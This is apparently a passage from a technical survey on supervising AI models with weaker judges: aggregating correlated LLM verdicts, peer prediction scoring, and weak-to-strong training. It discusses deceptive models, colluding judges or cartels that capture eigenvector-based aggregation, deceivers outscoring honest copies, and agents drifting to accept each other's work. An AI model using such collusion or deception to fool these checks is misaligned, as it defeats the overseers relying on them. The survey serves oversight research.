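Values of −0.8, −0.6 and 0.5 would produce the same three products. If these were the true values, C would be the only honest judge, and every combined verdict would need to be reversed. Collecting more verdicts can't show which set of values is correct, because both sets predict the same votes.

One solution is to assume that most judges are better than chance, which picks out the right version here. The other is to use trusted labels. The judges' agreements have determined everything except one sign, so the user can test the whole panel at once. The weighted vote has a J of either 0.83 or −0.83, so the bound used earlier for testing one judge's sign requires only nine labels, or ten for a balanced set, compared with 24 for testing C by itself.

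### Larger panels and cartels

Dawid and Skene fitted their model by repeated guessing. In the usual version, the user takes the majority verdict as a first guess at the truth, estimates each judge's error rates against it, uses those rates to make a better guess, and repeats the last two steps until the estimates stop changing. Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013) point out in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* that this method can settle on a poor answer if the first guess is bad.

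They propose a more direct route. For any two judges with independent errors, the covariance of their votes is

$$\text{Cov}(v_i, v_j) = (1-b^2)\,J_i J_j,$$

where $b$ is the share of correct outputs minus the share of incorrect ones. This holds even if a judge's accuracy differs between the two kinds of output. A table of the covariances for all pairs therefore has a very simple structure, called rank one: apart from the diagonal, each row is a multiple of the same list of numbers. That list, the table's leading eigenvector, is proportional to the judges' J values, again up to one common sign.

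Parisi and colleagues simulated 100 judges with J values spread between −0.4 and 0.6, each voting on 600 questions. The method, without using any labels, ranked the best judge first at least 80% of the time and in the top five more than 99% of the time.

These methods can fail when judges share errors. Three copies of one model agree on everything, so all their products are 1. The calculation then gives each copy a J of 1, even if it is right only 70% of the time.

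Hostile judges can create such agreement on purpose. Parisi and colleagues studied a cartel whose members vote according to a secret answer key, which adds a second pattern of agreement to the covariance table. If the key is unrelated to the truth, the leading eigenvector follows the stronger pattern. The honest pattern's strength is the sum of $J^2$ over the honest judges. The cartel's is the sum over its members, with $J$ measured against the secret key instead of the truth. In simulations with 20% of the judges in a cartel, weighting votes by the eigenvector still gave nearly perfect verdicts, while majority voting did much worse.

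But squaring J gives extra weight to tight coordination. If 79 honest judges each have a J of 0.5 and 21 colluders always vote alike, the honest pattern has a strength of 79 × 0.25 = 19.75 and the colluders' pattern has a strength of 21. The eigenvector would then follow the colluders, and its verdicts would be right half the time, while a plain majority vote would be right about 99% of the time. The eigenvector is safer when the honest judges are accurate and the colluders are few or loosely coordinated, but a user who suspects close coordination can't rely on it.

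### When most raters may be hostile

Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, do without an honest majority. In their setting, a user wants the best items from a large collection, such as the top quarter of the essays in an online course. Each rater scores a random selection of items from 0 to 1. They assume the following:

- At least a share $\alpha$ of the raters are reliable. The user knows $\alpha$ but not who the reliable raters are.
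- If the user would rate one item well above another, a reliable rater's scores favour the same item on average. Reliable raters may be harsh or lenient, but they err independently.
- The other raters may do anything, including colluding with full knowledge of how the reliable raters behave.
- The user also rates a small random sample of items, after everyone else has finished, so that nobody can adapt to the user's choices.

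The reliable raters agree about which items are best, so they form a large group with similar preferences. If $\alpha$ is a quarter, at most four separate groups of that size can exist, and the user only has to find out which one to trust. But two raters will rarely have scored the same items, so the user can't compare them directly.

1. It fills in a table with a row for each rater and a column for each item, marking the items that the rater would probably put in the top share $\beta$. It chooses marks that fit the scores as well as possible, while a limit on the table's nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values) keeps the number of different patterns among the rows low. This pools information from raters with similar preferences.
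2. It checks each row against the user's own ratings and keeps the share $\alpha$ of rows whose marked items the user rated highest. It then averages those rows and turns the average into a final selection.

Each row can mark only a share $\beta$ of the items. Without this limit, a spammer could gain extra influence by giving top scores to a random half of the items while honest raters give high scores to only a few.

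If there are as many raters as items, the selected items are, with 99% probability, at most $\varepsilon$ worse on average than the true best ones, as long as the number of ratings from each rater, $k$, and from the user, $k_0$, are at least some constant times

$$k \sim \frac{1}{\beta\alpha^3\varepsilon^4}, \qquad k_0 \sim \frac{\log(1/\alpha\beta\varepsilon)}{\beta\varepsilon^2}.$$

Neither number grows with the number of items or raters, so the user's work stays the same. This version of the guarantee applies to reliable raters whose scores match the user's on average. For raters who only accept or reject, the permitted loss is roughly proportional to 1/J.

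If a quarter of the raters are reliable and the user wants the top quarter of the items with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the formulas give about 2.6 million ratings per rater and 2,000 from the user, before multiplying by the unknown constants. Steinhardt and colleagues think the number per rater could be much lower, and the formula they hope for would give about 550. The user's number can't be reduced as much, because when $\alpha$ is no larger than $\beta$, any method needs at least about $1/(\beta\varepsilon^2)$ ratings from the user, or 400 here, again up to a constant. The theorem is better read as a proof that a hostile majority can be overcome than as a practical guide to how many ratings to collect.

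### Why the user's own ratings are necessary

Suppose again that a quarter of the raters are reliable. The hostile raters can split into three groups of the same size, and each group can copy the reliable raters' behaviour exactly, but with the items shuffled. For example, one group might give essay 12 the scores that the reliable raters give essay 700. All four groups then have the same internal agreement, spread of scores and rate of random error. Nothing in the ratings distinguishes the reliable group from the other three, so any method without outside information must guess which group is reliable.

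Finding the common sign in the three-judge example is a small version of this problem, with two candidates instead of four. In both cases, agreement reduces the possibilities to a short list, and the user chooses from it using trusted judgments. This takes few judgments, so the user's work does not grow with the size of the collection.

The guarantee covers only average quality, so a hostile group, like the patient adversary described earlier, could rate almost everything honestly and still get one dangerous item into the selection. The guarantee also requires the user to rate the sampled items correctly, which a weak judge cannot do on tasks it cannot check.

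### Other ways to find the honest judges

In *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion*, Ma and Olshevsky (2020) keep Dawid and Skene's model for the honest judges and let the rest behave arbitrarily. The matrix of covariances among honest judges still has rank one, but a hostile judge's row may contain anything. The algorithm repeatedly estimates each judge's skill from its covariances with the other judges. Each covariance implies a value for the skill, and the algorithm discards the $F$ highest and $F$ lowest values before averaging the rest. This resembles Guo and Kong's trimming rule for a single question, but it trims skill estimates based on many questions.

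If the user assigns tasks to random pairs of judges, the share of hostile judges that the method can tolerate falls very slowly as the panel grows, and is still about 16% for ten billion judges. In tests on 17 real datasets with added adversaries, the method did best on 16, and on some of the larger ones it tolerated nearly half the judges being hostile. Without added adversaries, other methods sometimes did better. The most damaging adversaries were wrong more often than right, coordinated closely, and shared tasks with many other judges.

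*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (Traganitis and Giannakis, 2021) sorts the judges into two groups according to whether their agreements fit the Dawid–Skene pattern. One judge known to be honest is enough to show which group to trust. The method then merges the untrusted group's votes into a single vote instead of discarding them. For yes-or-no questions, it could in principle work with only five honest judges, however many hostile ones there are. It assumes that the hostile judges cannot see the honest ones' answers.

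| Method | Hostile judges it can tolerate | What identifies the honest ones |
|---|---|---|
| Parisi | A minority, if not too closely coordinated | Most judges beat chance |
| Ma and Olshevsky | A minority | An honest majority |
| Traganitis and Giannakis | Possibly a majority | One trusted judge, or an honest majority |
| Steinhardt | A majority | The user's own ratings |

All four methods assume that the honest judges err independently. This is a reasonable starting point for strangers on a crowdsourcing site, but less so for language models, which learn from much of the same text.

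### Nine language models, about two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measures how far a panel of nine language models falls short of independence. The models came from seven developers and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, they read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The reference answer was the most common choice among 100 people.

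Kohli recorded where each judge was wrong and calculated the correlation between errors for every pair of judges. The average was $\bar\phi = 0.391$. The Kish formula, which survey statisticians use for samples of people who resemble each other, converts this into a number of effective votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\phi} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} = 2.18.$$

Averaging these nine votes reduces random variation about as much as averaging two independent votes. If the average correlation stayed at 0.391, even an unlimited number of judges would reduce it only as much as about 2.6 independent votes (1/0.391).

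Majority voting was 72.0% accurate, compared with about 94% in a simulation of independent judges with the same individual error rates. The best single judge, Qwen3-32B, was 71.8% accurate. On three other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points, but identifying that judge requires trusted labels.

Unanimity was also weak evidence that a verdict was correct. The judges all agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of those, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. The 12 AI checks that all passed a flawed proof of the Manin constant conjecture had the same problem.

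Using judges from different developers hardly helped. Errors were almost as strongly correlated between models from different developers (0.389) as between models from the same developer (about 0.44), and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered the number of effective votes to 1.94.

Some of the correlation may come from the reference answers. Many of the sentence pairs are ambiguous, and if nine judges all choose a defensible answer that 45 of the 100 people also chose, their answers are counted as nine shared errors. But the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, and 1.99 on RewardBench, where judges compare two answers and one is known to be better.

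### Modelling the shared bias

If judges share a bias, such as one toward long answers, the user can try to estimate it along with quality. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) treats each judge's score as a mixture of the output's quality, one or more hidden biases that affect several judges (called confounders), and the judge's own noise. The method has two versions, both of which estimate the hidden factors without labels.

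CARE-SVD is for numerical scores. It splits the inverse of the covariance table into two parts, one for direct links between a few pairs of judges and one for hidden factors that affect many judges. It assumes the strongest hidden factor is quality and weights the judges accordingly.

CARE-Tensor handles cases where quality and bias each have two states, such as good or bad and long or short. It sorts the judges into three groups whose scores are independent once these hidden states are known. It then extends the three-judge calculation by multiplying scores across the groups, which gives enough information to recover the average scores for all four combinations of quality and bias.

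Zhao and colleagues tested CARE on 12 datasets with panels of 11 to 20 small models. On the six datasets with numerical ratings, CARE-SVD always came closest to the human ratings. Its error was between 5% and 33% lower than that of a simple average, and up to 26.8% lower than that of majority voting, which is a poor way to combine numerical scores. The table shows accuracy on the other six datasets.

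| Dataset | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 51.7% | 54.6% | 58.0% | 56.4% |
| CivilComments | 69.1% | 73.5% | 77.8% | 74.9% |
| PKU-BETTER | 70.1% | 55.1% | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| PKU-SAFER | 69.8% | 54.8% | 69.0% | 73.1% |
| SHP | 62.6% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 69.5% |
| Summarize | 60.0% | 70.5% | 69.5% | 81.4% |

CARE-Tensor beat majority voting and Dawid–Skene every time, but CARE-SVD, another version of the method, did worse than majority voting on three datasets. CARE-Tensor also gave some protection against short texts that trick judges into accepting a wrong answer. Majority voting accepted between 44% and 67% of the wrong answers, depending on the text. CARE-Tensor accepted none with two of the six texts and 37–50% with the other four.

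### How much can better aggregation recover?

Kohli is much more pessimistic. On the sentence pairs, Dawid–Skene scored 70.7%, slightly worse than majority voting, and weighting judges by their measured accuracy scored 72.2%. Across four datasets, these methods closed at most 11% of the gap between majority voting's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges. A method that used the measured correlations closed 21% on one dataset but did worse than majority voting on another. Kohli concludes that the judges together are worth only about two independent votes, and that no weighting can increase that number. Kohli argues that confounder-aware methods face the same limit, but did not test CARE.

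The Kish formula does not support such a general conclusion, because it describes an equally weighted average. Suppose one judge's score is quality plus bias, and another's is quality plus twice the bias. Their errors are perfectly correlated, so they count as a single effective vote. But doubling the first score and subtracting the second cancels the bias and leaves the quality. If both judges had the same amount of bias, no combination of their scores could separate it from quality. The similar correlations within and between developers suggest that Kohli's panel may be closer to this equal-bias case.

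The two sets of results are hard to compare. Kohli used larger models and recorded only which answer they chose. Zhao and colleagues used models with at most 14 billion parameters and kept their numerical scores, which preserve more information about a bias. Zhao and colleagues' main results also omit a comparison with the best single judge, which was the comparison that most weakened the case for Kohli's panel.

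A rough comparison is still possible because even independent judges can't be more than 100% accurate. On Summarize, CARE-Tensor raised accuracy from 60.0% to 81.4%, closing at least half of the gap to independent judges. Dawid–Skene closed at least a quarter of it, well above Kohli's 11%, even though it doesn't account for shared bias. So how much aggregation can recover depends heavily on the judges and the task, and 11% is not a general limit. Running CARE on numerical scores from Kohli's nine judges would be a more direct test.

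CARE can also mistake a bias for quality. CARE-SVD assumes that quality is the strongest factor the judges' scores share. If a preference for confident wording affects every judge more than quality does, the method will reward confident wording, much as the eigenvector follows a well-coordinated cartel. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated outputs to identify the quality factor when this is a risk. A few trusted ratings also resolve the common sign and the shuffled groups of raters, which, like this problem, can't be resolved from the judges' agreement alone.

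## Scoring answers by how well they predict other answers

A weak model that can't tell whether an answer is correct may still be able to tell whether it makes another model's answer easier to predict. Peer prediction turns such estimates into scores. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) used peer prediction to evaluate and train language models with the help of much smaller ones. The small model only estimates how likely one model's answer is, with and without seeing another's.

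### Paying raters when there is no answer key

Economists developed peer prediction for opinions that nobody can check, such as online reviews. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) gives the example of a product that is equally likely to be good or bad. A good product satisfies 85% of its users and a bad one 45%, so 65% are satisfied overall. Suppose a website pays reviewers for agreeing with the next reviewer. A dissatisfied user can then expect to earn more by claiming to be satisfied, because the next user still has a 54% chance of being satisfied.

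Their method rewards prediction instead of agreement. The website uses each review to forecast another user's review, then pays the logarithm of the probability it gave to what the other user reported. After a "satisfied" review, it expects another with a probability of 71%, and after a "dissatisfied" one, 54%. A dissatisfied user can therefore expect

$$\text{honest: } 0.54\ln 0.54 + 0.46\ln 0.46 = -0.69, \qquad \text{lying: } 0.54\ln 0.71 + 0.46\ln 0.29 = -0.75.$$

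The website can add a constant to make the payments positive. Lying costs money because it makes the forecast worse.

Honesty is a Nash equilibrium here, meaning nobody gains by lying while everyone else is honest. But there are other equilibria. In one, all users write "satisfied" without trying the product, and each gets ln 0.71, or −0.34, while honest users average −0.63.

The website also has to know the 85% and 45% in advance. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) describes two ways to avoid this requirement. One is to ask the respondents, as in the Bayesian Truth Serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004. Each person gives an answer and forecasts how many others will give each answer, and the method rewards answers that are more common than forecast.

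A puzzle from slides by Qiu and colleagues shows why this scoring can favour a knowledgeable minority. How many times does a circle of radius 1 turn while rolling once around a circle of radius 3? The obvious answer is 3, but the correct answer is 4. People who answer 4 can guess that most others will say 3, but people who answer 3 rarely expect anyone to say 4. If 20% of people answer 4 and the typical forecast was 10%, that answer scores ln(0.20/0.10), or 0.69. The other 80% answer 3, against a forecast of 90%, so that answer scores −0.12.

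The other way is to use many questions. For yes-or-no answers, Dasgupta and Ghosh showed in 2013 that a website can reward two raters for agreeing on a question, then subtract an amount based on how often their answers to different questions match. Raters who always write "satisfied" then earn nothing. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) extended this to questions with more than two answers. Under its method, no equilibrium rewards raters more than honesty does, and raters who skip the work of forming an opinion earn strictly less.

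### Source, target and expert

Schoenebeck and Yu's *Two Strongly Truthful Mechanisms for Three Heterogeneous Agents Answering One Question* (2023) uses three roles. The source gives the answer that is scored, and the target gives another answer. The expert predicts the target's answer twice, before and after seeing the source's answer. According to the survey *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), respondents don't know whether they are the source or the target, so both have a reason to answer informatively.

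In Qiu and colleagues' version, strong models take turns as source and target, and one or more weak models serve as experts. If $A_s$ is the source's answer and $A_t$ the target's, the source earns

$$\log \Pr(A_t \mid A_s) - \log \Pr(A_t).$$

Suppose the expert initially gives the target's answer a probability of 0.25. An honest source's answer raises this to 0.50, so the source earns ln(0.50/0.25) = 0.69. A deceptive source's answer lowers it to 0.20, so that source earns ln(0.20/0.25) = −0.22.

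The full procedure for one question has three steps:

1. Every participating model answers the question.
2. For each pair of source and target, the expert sees three earlier questions with the target's answers, followed by the new question. In a second run, it also sees the source's answers to all four. Software records the probability that the expert gives to the target's exact text each time.
3. The software adds up each source's scores over all targets and experts, and ranks the answers.

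The answers were typically 300 to 1,000 words long, so the probability of any exact text was tiny, but the difference in log-probability between the two runs was still usable. In one example, the log-probability was −309.0 without the source's answer and −325.4 with it, for a score of −16.4. The reasoning makes up most of the text, so it affects the score much more than the final answer does.

The basic algorithm also pairs each answer with itself, but the proofs exclude these pairings. An answer is easy to predict once it has been seen, so these pairings give more points to answers that were hard to guess beforehand, including long or odd ones. In an example with three participants, one got 24.3 of its 33.8 points from these pairings.

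### What the theorems guarantee

The first theorem assumes that all participants and experts share a prior, meaning that before seeing any answers they have the same beliefs about how the participants' answers are related. Then everyone answering honestly is a Nash equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher expected score. An honest source's average score equals the mutual information between its answer and the target's, which measures how much one reveals about the other. Distorting answers can't increase this mutual information. In the earlier example, an honest reviewer averages +0.015 under this score, while one who always writes "satisfied" when the others are honest averages −0.009.

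"Honest" here means reporting one's own answer, whether or not it is correct. Schoenebeck and Yu also point out that honest reporting scores no higher than a permutation equilibrium, in which everyone relabels their answers consistently. If all reviewers swapped "satisfied" and "dissatisfied" and the expert knew it, the scores would stay the same. The same ambiguity of sign arises when a user combines judges' verdicts by agreement.

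The second theorem allows the priors to differ if participants and experts come from the same population, their beliefs differ by a limited amount, and there are enough of them. Honesty is then an approximate equilibrium, where lying gains at most a small amount $\varepsilon$. For a question with four options, where everyone considers each option at least 1% likely, the theorem requires about 7,500 participants and as many experts to keep $\varepsilon$ to 0.1 with 95% probability. The experiments used 2 to 16 participants, often with one expert. That expert was usually a much smaller model, so it hardly came from the same population as the participants.

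An equilibrium result also doesn't guarantee that training will reach that equilibrium. Training can settle on another one or stop before reaching any. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) cites an experiment in which people told the truth more often for a fixed payment than for peer prediction payments. Qiu and colleagues trained one model on a fixed set of answer pairs, and their slides list training all three roles together as future work.

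The score gives a model no reason to reveal something that only it knows, because that information doesn't help predict the other models' answers. This is a serious gap if the aim is to supervise a model that knows more than all the others. The slides suggest using a large and diverse group of models, so that no model can be sure it is the only one to know something, but call this more of a heuristic than a robust solution.

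### Does the expert have to be honest?

Qiu and colleagues write that the expert need not be inherently honest, but in the caption of their main diagram they assume it is. In the theory, a reward makes the expert honest. The reward is the logarithm of the probability the expert gave to the target's answer, so the expert maximizes its expected reward by reporting its true estimate. In the experiments, Qiu and colleagues gave the experts no such reward. They used existing small models and relied on evidence that weak models tend not to deceive.

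The results therefore depend on the expert's honesty, though not on its ability to judge the answers. If a dishonest expert lowered its second estimate from 0.50 to 0.10, the honest source in the worked example would score −0.92 instead of +0.69. Reading the probabilities directly from the model makes such lying harder, but someone could still train an expert to do it.

### Retraining a deceptive model

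Qiu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers and then tried to repair it. They collected new answers from four copies of the original model, one of which was told to deceive. SmolLM-135M, about one sixtieth the size, served as the expert. They then trained the deceptive model on 120,000 pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers using direct preference optimisation, a method that teaches a model to favour one answer over another.

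The questions came from a set of 37,079 covering 85 subjects, and the answer keys served only to measure accuracy. The original model scored 50.8%.

| Steps of deceptive training | Accuracy afterwards | Accuracy after 6,400 steps of repair | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 43.1% | 47.7% | 60% |
| 5,000 | 37.5% | 44.1% | 50% |
| 7,000 | 34.2% | 43.2% | 54% |

Most of the recovery came in the first 1,600 steps, and accuracy barely changed after 3,200. As a baseline, Qiu and colleagues replaced the peer prediction scores with direct ratings of answer quality from SmolLM-135M or from Mistral-7B, which is about 50 times larger. Peer prediction with the tiny expert recovered more accuracy than either model's ratings did.

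Three of the four participants were honest copies of the undamaged model, so the damaged model could learn to imitate its undamaged version by training on the preferred answers. The experiment shows that the scores can identify good answers in such a group, but not that training with them can make a model more accurate than the group it learns from. Peer prediction training had little effect on the original Llama model.

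### Small experts and large models

The next experiments tested how well scores separate honest participants from deceptive ones. The participants in each test were copies of a single model with 2, 8 or 27 billion parameters. Qiu and colleagues told some copies to answer honestly and others to give false but convincing answers. The experts and judges had between 135 million and 7 billion parameters. The researchers fitted a logistic regression that predicts honesty from the score and measured its cross-entropy loss, which is lower when the predictions are better. Predicting a 50% chance of honesty every time gives a loss of about 0.69.

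The direct judges rated each answer from 1 to 10. When the participants were 5 to 20 times the judge's size, these ratings predicted honesty worse than random guessing. A judge that consistently prefers deceptive answers has a negative J, so the user would have to invert its ratings. Peer prediction improved with more participants and a larger size gap, and it worked well even when the participants were more than 100 times the expert's size.

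They explain this by comparing the expert to a juror, the target to a defendant and the source to an informant. A capable juror can work out much of the case alone, so the informant's testimony changes little. A weak juror has to rely on it, so honest testimony helps more and false testimony does more damage.

The trend held when judges saw up to six examples of rated answers and when the participants came from different model families. It also held for a model that had learned, through ordinary training on human feedback, to mislead people. However, the judges could output only a number, without reasoning first, so they are a fairly weak baseline.

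Honesty and correctness are also different targets, since an honest model can be wrong. The table shows how strongly each method's scores correlated with correct answers. The participating models had between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters. The consistency column is for a method that scores answers by their consistency.

| Size of expert or judge | Peer prediction | Consistency | Direct judge |
|---|---|---|---|
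| 135M | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 360M | 0.10 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| 0.5B | 0.19 | 0.08 | −0.02 |
| 1B | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3B | −0.04 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| 7B | −0.16 | 0.15 | 0.24 |

With the largest expert, wrong answers tended to get higher peer prediction scores than right ones. The juror analogy explains why the scores might become less informative as the expert improves, but not why they would favor wrong answers. The largest direct judge also did better than peer prediction did with any expert, so peer prediction is most useful when no capable judge is available.

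Results depend on more than the expert's size. In another test, Qiu and colleagues measured how often an honest copy of a model outscored a deceptive copy, using 36 pairings of expert and participant. Averaged over six participant models, the honest copy scored higher 70% of the time with the 360-million-parameter SmolLM as expert, 58% with Qwen2.5-3B and 74% with Qwen2.5-7B. Results also varied by subject. The correlation between average score and average accuracy was 0.80 for mathematics, 0.02 for the humanities and −0.56 for general knowledge.

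### When deceptive models are the majority

The theorems cover the case where one participant lies and the others stay honest. If several lie in similar ways, their answers can predict each other. In the review example, if everyone swaps "satisfied" and "dissatisfied" but the expert takes the reviews at face value, the average score rises from 0.015 to 0.073. This happens because the expert expects "dissatisfied" reviews to be rare and gives more credit for predicting them.

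Qiu and colleagues tested groups of four copies of Llama-3.1-8B with one, two or three deceptive members. With Mistral-7B as the expert, a single deceiver scored below the honest copies, but two or three deceivers scored above them. With the much smaller SmolLM-360M as the expert, the honest copies still scored higher when there were two deceivers, but results were mixed when there were three.

They also tested whether each participant would score higher by being honest while the others' answers stayed the same. With SmolLM-360M, being honest raised participants' scores overall in every group, even with three deceivers. This is encouraging for training, where each model responds to its own incentives, but it doesn't help an evaluator decide which answers to trust. The deceivers also followed separate instructions to mislead, so the experiment didn't cover the harder case of a group that had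 agreed on the same false answer.

Collusion can also develop without a plan. *PROVE* (2026) studies AI agents that learn from feedback while reviewing each other's work. If another agent's work is correct with probability $p$, accepting it without evidence earns 10$p$ points on average and rejecting it earns 10(1 − $p$). When $p$ is 0.8, accepting earns 8 points and rejecting earns 2, so the agents drift towards accepting everything. A penalty for accepting bad work can prevent this, but the right size depends on $p$, which changes during training.

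### Shared misconceptions

Models don't have to be deceptive for false answers to predict each other. Return to the rolling circle, and suppose three of the other models answer 3 and one answers 4. The expert initially gives the answer 3 a probability of 0.60. It raises this to 0.75 if the source says 3 and lowers it to 0.375 if the source says 4. The average scores are

$$\text{source says 3: } 0.75\ln\tfrac{0.75}{0.60} + 0.25\ln\tfrac{0.25}{0.40} = 0.05,$$

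$$\text{source says 4: } 0.75\ln\tfrac{0.375}{0.60} + 0.25\ln\tfrac{0.625}{0.40} = -0.24.$$

This doesn't contradict the theorems, which are about the average score over all the answers the other models might give, conditional on the source's information. But training compares answers to the same question, so here it would reinforce the popular mistake.

Such mistakes are common among language models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but a vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent gain in accuracy from polling models on five benchmarks, even at 25 times the cost of a single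 answer. Both studies counted answers instead of computing peer prediction scores, so they are only indirect evidence against the method.

*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) is more positive about consensus when models make different mistakes, because their wrong answers then differ from each other while their right answers match. But it identifies a "shared-error floor", the probability that all the models give the same wrong answer. No measure of agreement can detect these shared errors.

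Qiu and colleagues propose using a large and diverse pool of models to counter collusion, which would also help with shared mistakes if the models were different enough. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) supports Kohli's finding that using judges from different developers hardly helps. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), more accurate models were more likely to agree when both were wrong, so the problem may get worse as models improve.

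A user who knows where a shared error comes from can try to remove its effect. *Evaluating LLM-contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) applies peer prediction to crowd workers who may be copying answers from a language model. If the user can obtain that model's answers, they can measure how much one worker's answer helps to predict another's beyond what the model's answers already predict. Copied answers add nothing to this prediction. The method doesn't work for a misconception that the user hasn't identified.

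Qiu and colleagues recommend testing several candidate experts on a small set of tasks with known answers and keeping the best. This test would have exposed the 7-billion-parameter expert that favoured wrong answers, but it would miss a misconception that appears only on questions too hard for anyone to label.

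## Training a stronger model on a weaker judge's labels

A weak model can score answers one at a time, as in peer prediction, or label thousands of examples for a stronger model to learn from. The stronger model, or student, often becomes more accurate than the weak judge, which it couldn't do by simply copying the judge. This effect is known as weak-to-strong generalisation. The student usually learns to give verdicts of its own, so it isn't searching for outputs that fool the judge, as a model can in reinforcement learning. If its verdicts are reliable, it can then judge other models.

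### The original experiment

At OpenAI, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked whether people could supervise models more capable than themselves. Small language models stood in for the people. Each experiment had three steps:

1. They trained a small model on correct labels for a task and had it label new examples. This model is the weak supervisor.
2. They trained a larger model, the student, on the supervisor's labels.
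3. They trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to find the best it could do.

The performance gap recovered (PGR) compares the three accuracies:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}},$$

where the ceiling is the accuracy from the third step. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means the weak labels worked as well as correct ones. In one experiment, the old image classifier AlexNet labelled photographs with 56.6% accuracy. A student built on a newer vision model reached 64.2% with those labels and 74.9% with correct ones, so its PGR was 7.6/18.3, or 0.42.

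The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family. On 22 language benchmarks, the typical PGR was above 0.2 even with the weakest supervisors, and often above 0.5 for the largest students. On chess puzzles, it ranged from about zero with the smallest supervisors to over 0.4 when the supervisor and student were close in size. PGR was lowest for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, usually about 0.1 and almost never above 0.2. Reward models do this same task, and it is the closest of the three to real oversight.

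Burns and colleagues could raise these figures on some tasks. In chess, it helped to go in small steps, with each model teaching a slightly larger one, but this did little or nothing for the other tasks. On the language benchmarks, they added a term to the training objective that strengthens the student's confidence in its own predictions. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes its ingredients, which combine as

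$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}(f, f_w) + \alpha\,\text{CE}(f, \hat f).$$

Here $f$ is the student's predicted probability, $f_w$ is the supervisor's label, $\hat f$ is $f$ rounded to 0 or 1, and CE is the cross-entropy loss. Suppose the student predicts that an answer is probably correct, but the supervisor labels it incorrect. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the formula is equivalent to replacing the supervisor's 0 with 0.5, so the label no longer pushes the student's prediction below 0.5. If the two agree, the label is unchanged. For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this method raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. For smaller students, it made results slightly worse.

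### Why a student can surpass its supervisor

A large model has already learned a lot before it sees the supervisor's labels, so the labels mainly have to show it which task to do. Errors in the labels do harm only if the model learns them too, and it can learn only errors it can represent.

Suppose a small model supervises a student by scoring answers, and each score is the answer's true quality plus two errors. The supervisor adds one point if the answer is long and subtracts one if it is short. It also adds or subtracts two points because of a quirk in how it splits words into pieces. If the two errors are unrelated and each is as often positive as negative, the supervisor's mean squared error is $1^2 + 2^2 = 5$. A student that can represent quality and length, but not the quirk, will learn quality plus the length error, because the quirk acts as random noise in the labels and averages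 out. The student's mean squared error is therefore 1.

Burns and colleagues tested two extreme kinds of labeling error on a set of science questions. When the supervisor used a subset of the student's own features, so that the student could reproduce the supervisor's errors, the student was hardly more accurate than the supervisor. When the labels were equally accurate but the errors were random, the student became much more accurate than its labels.

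Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved how much a student must gain from this filtering. Write $\text{MSE}(a,b)$ for the mean squared difference between $a$ and $b$. Then

$$\text{MSE}(\text{student}, \text{truth}) \le \text{MSE}(\text{supervisor}, \text{truth}) - \text{MSE}(\text{student}, \text{supervisor}).$$

The last term is the misfit, the amount by which the trained student still disagrees with its training labels. The student improves on the supervisor by at least this amount. In the example, the misfit is 4, and 5 − 4 = 1.

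The theorem requires the student to find the best fit to the supervisor's labels within a convex set of functions, meaning that the average of any two functions in the set is also in it. The set is convex when training adjusts only the model's last linear layer. The true function must also be in the set. The proof is a version of Pythagoras' theorem. The student is the point of the set closest to the supervisor, and the true function is another point of the set, so the triangle between the three has an angle of at least 90° at the student. The squared distance from the supervisor to the true function is therefore at least the sum of the squares of the other two sides. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends the inequality to classification.

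Capacity alone therefore doesn't help. A student that could represent any function would fit every label, including the wrong ones, so its misfit would be zero. The student needs a representation in which the truth is easy to express and the supervisor's errors are not.

Using the theorem to measure how much the student has improved requires assuming that the student can represent the truth. Measuring the misfit takes no trusted labels, but unlabelled data can't confirm that assumption.

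### Why the most accurate supervisor can be the worst choice

If a student inherits only part of its supervisor's error, the supervisor's accuracy is a poor guide to how accurate the student will be. Below are three hypothetical supervisors for a student that can represent the truth.

| Supervisor | Mean squared error | Part the student filters out | Error of the trained student |
|---|---|---|---|
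| A | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| C | 10 | 9.5 | 0.5 |

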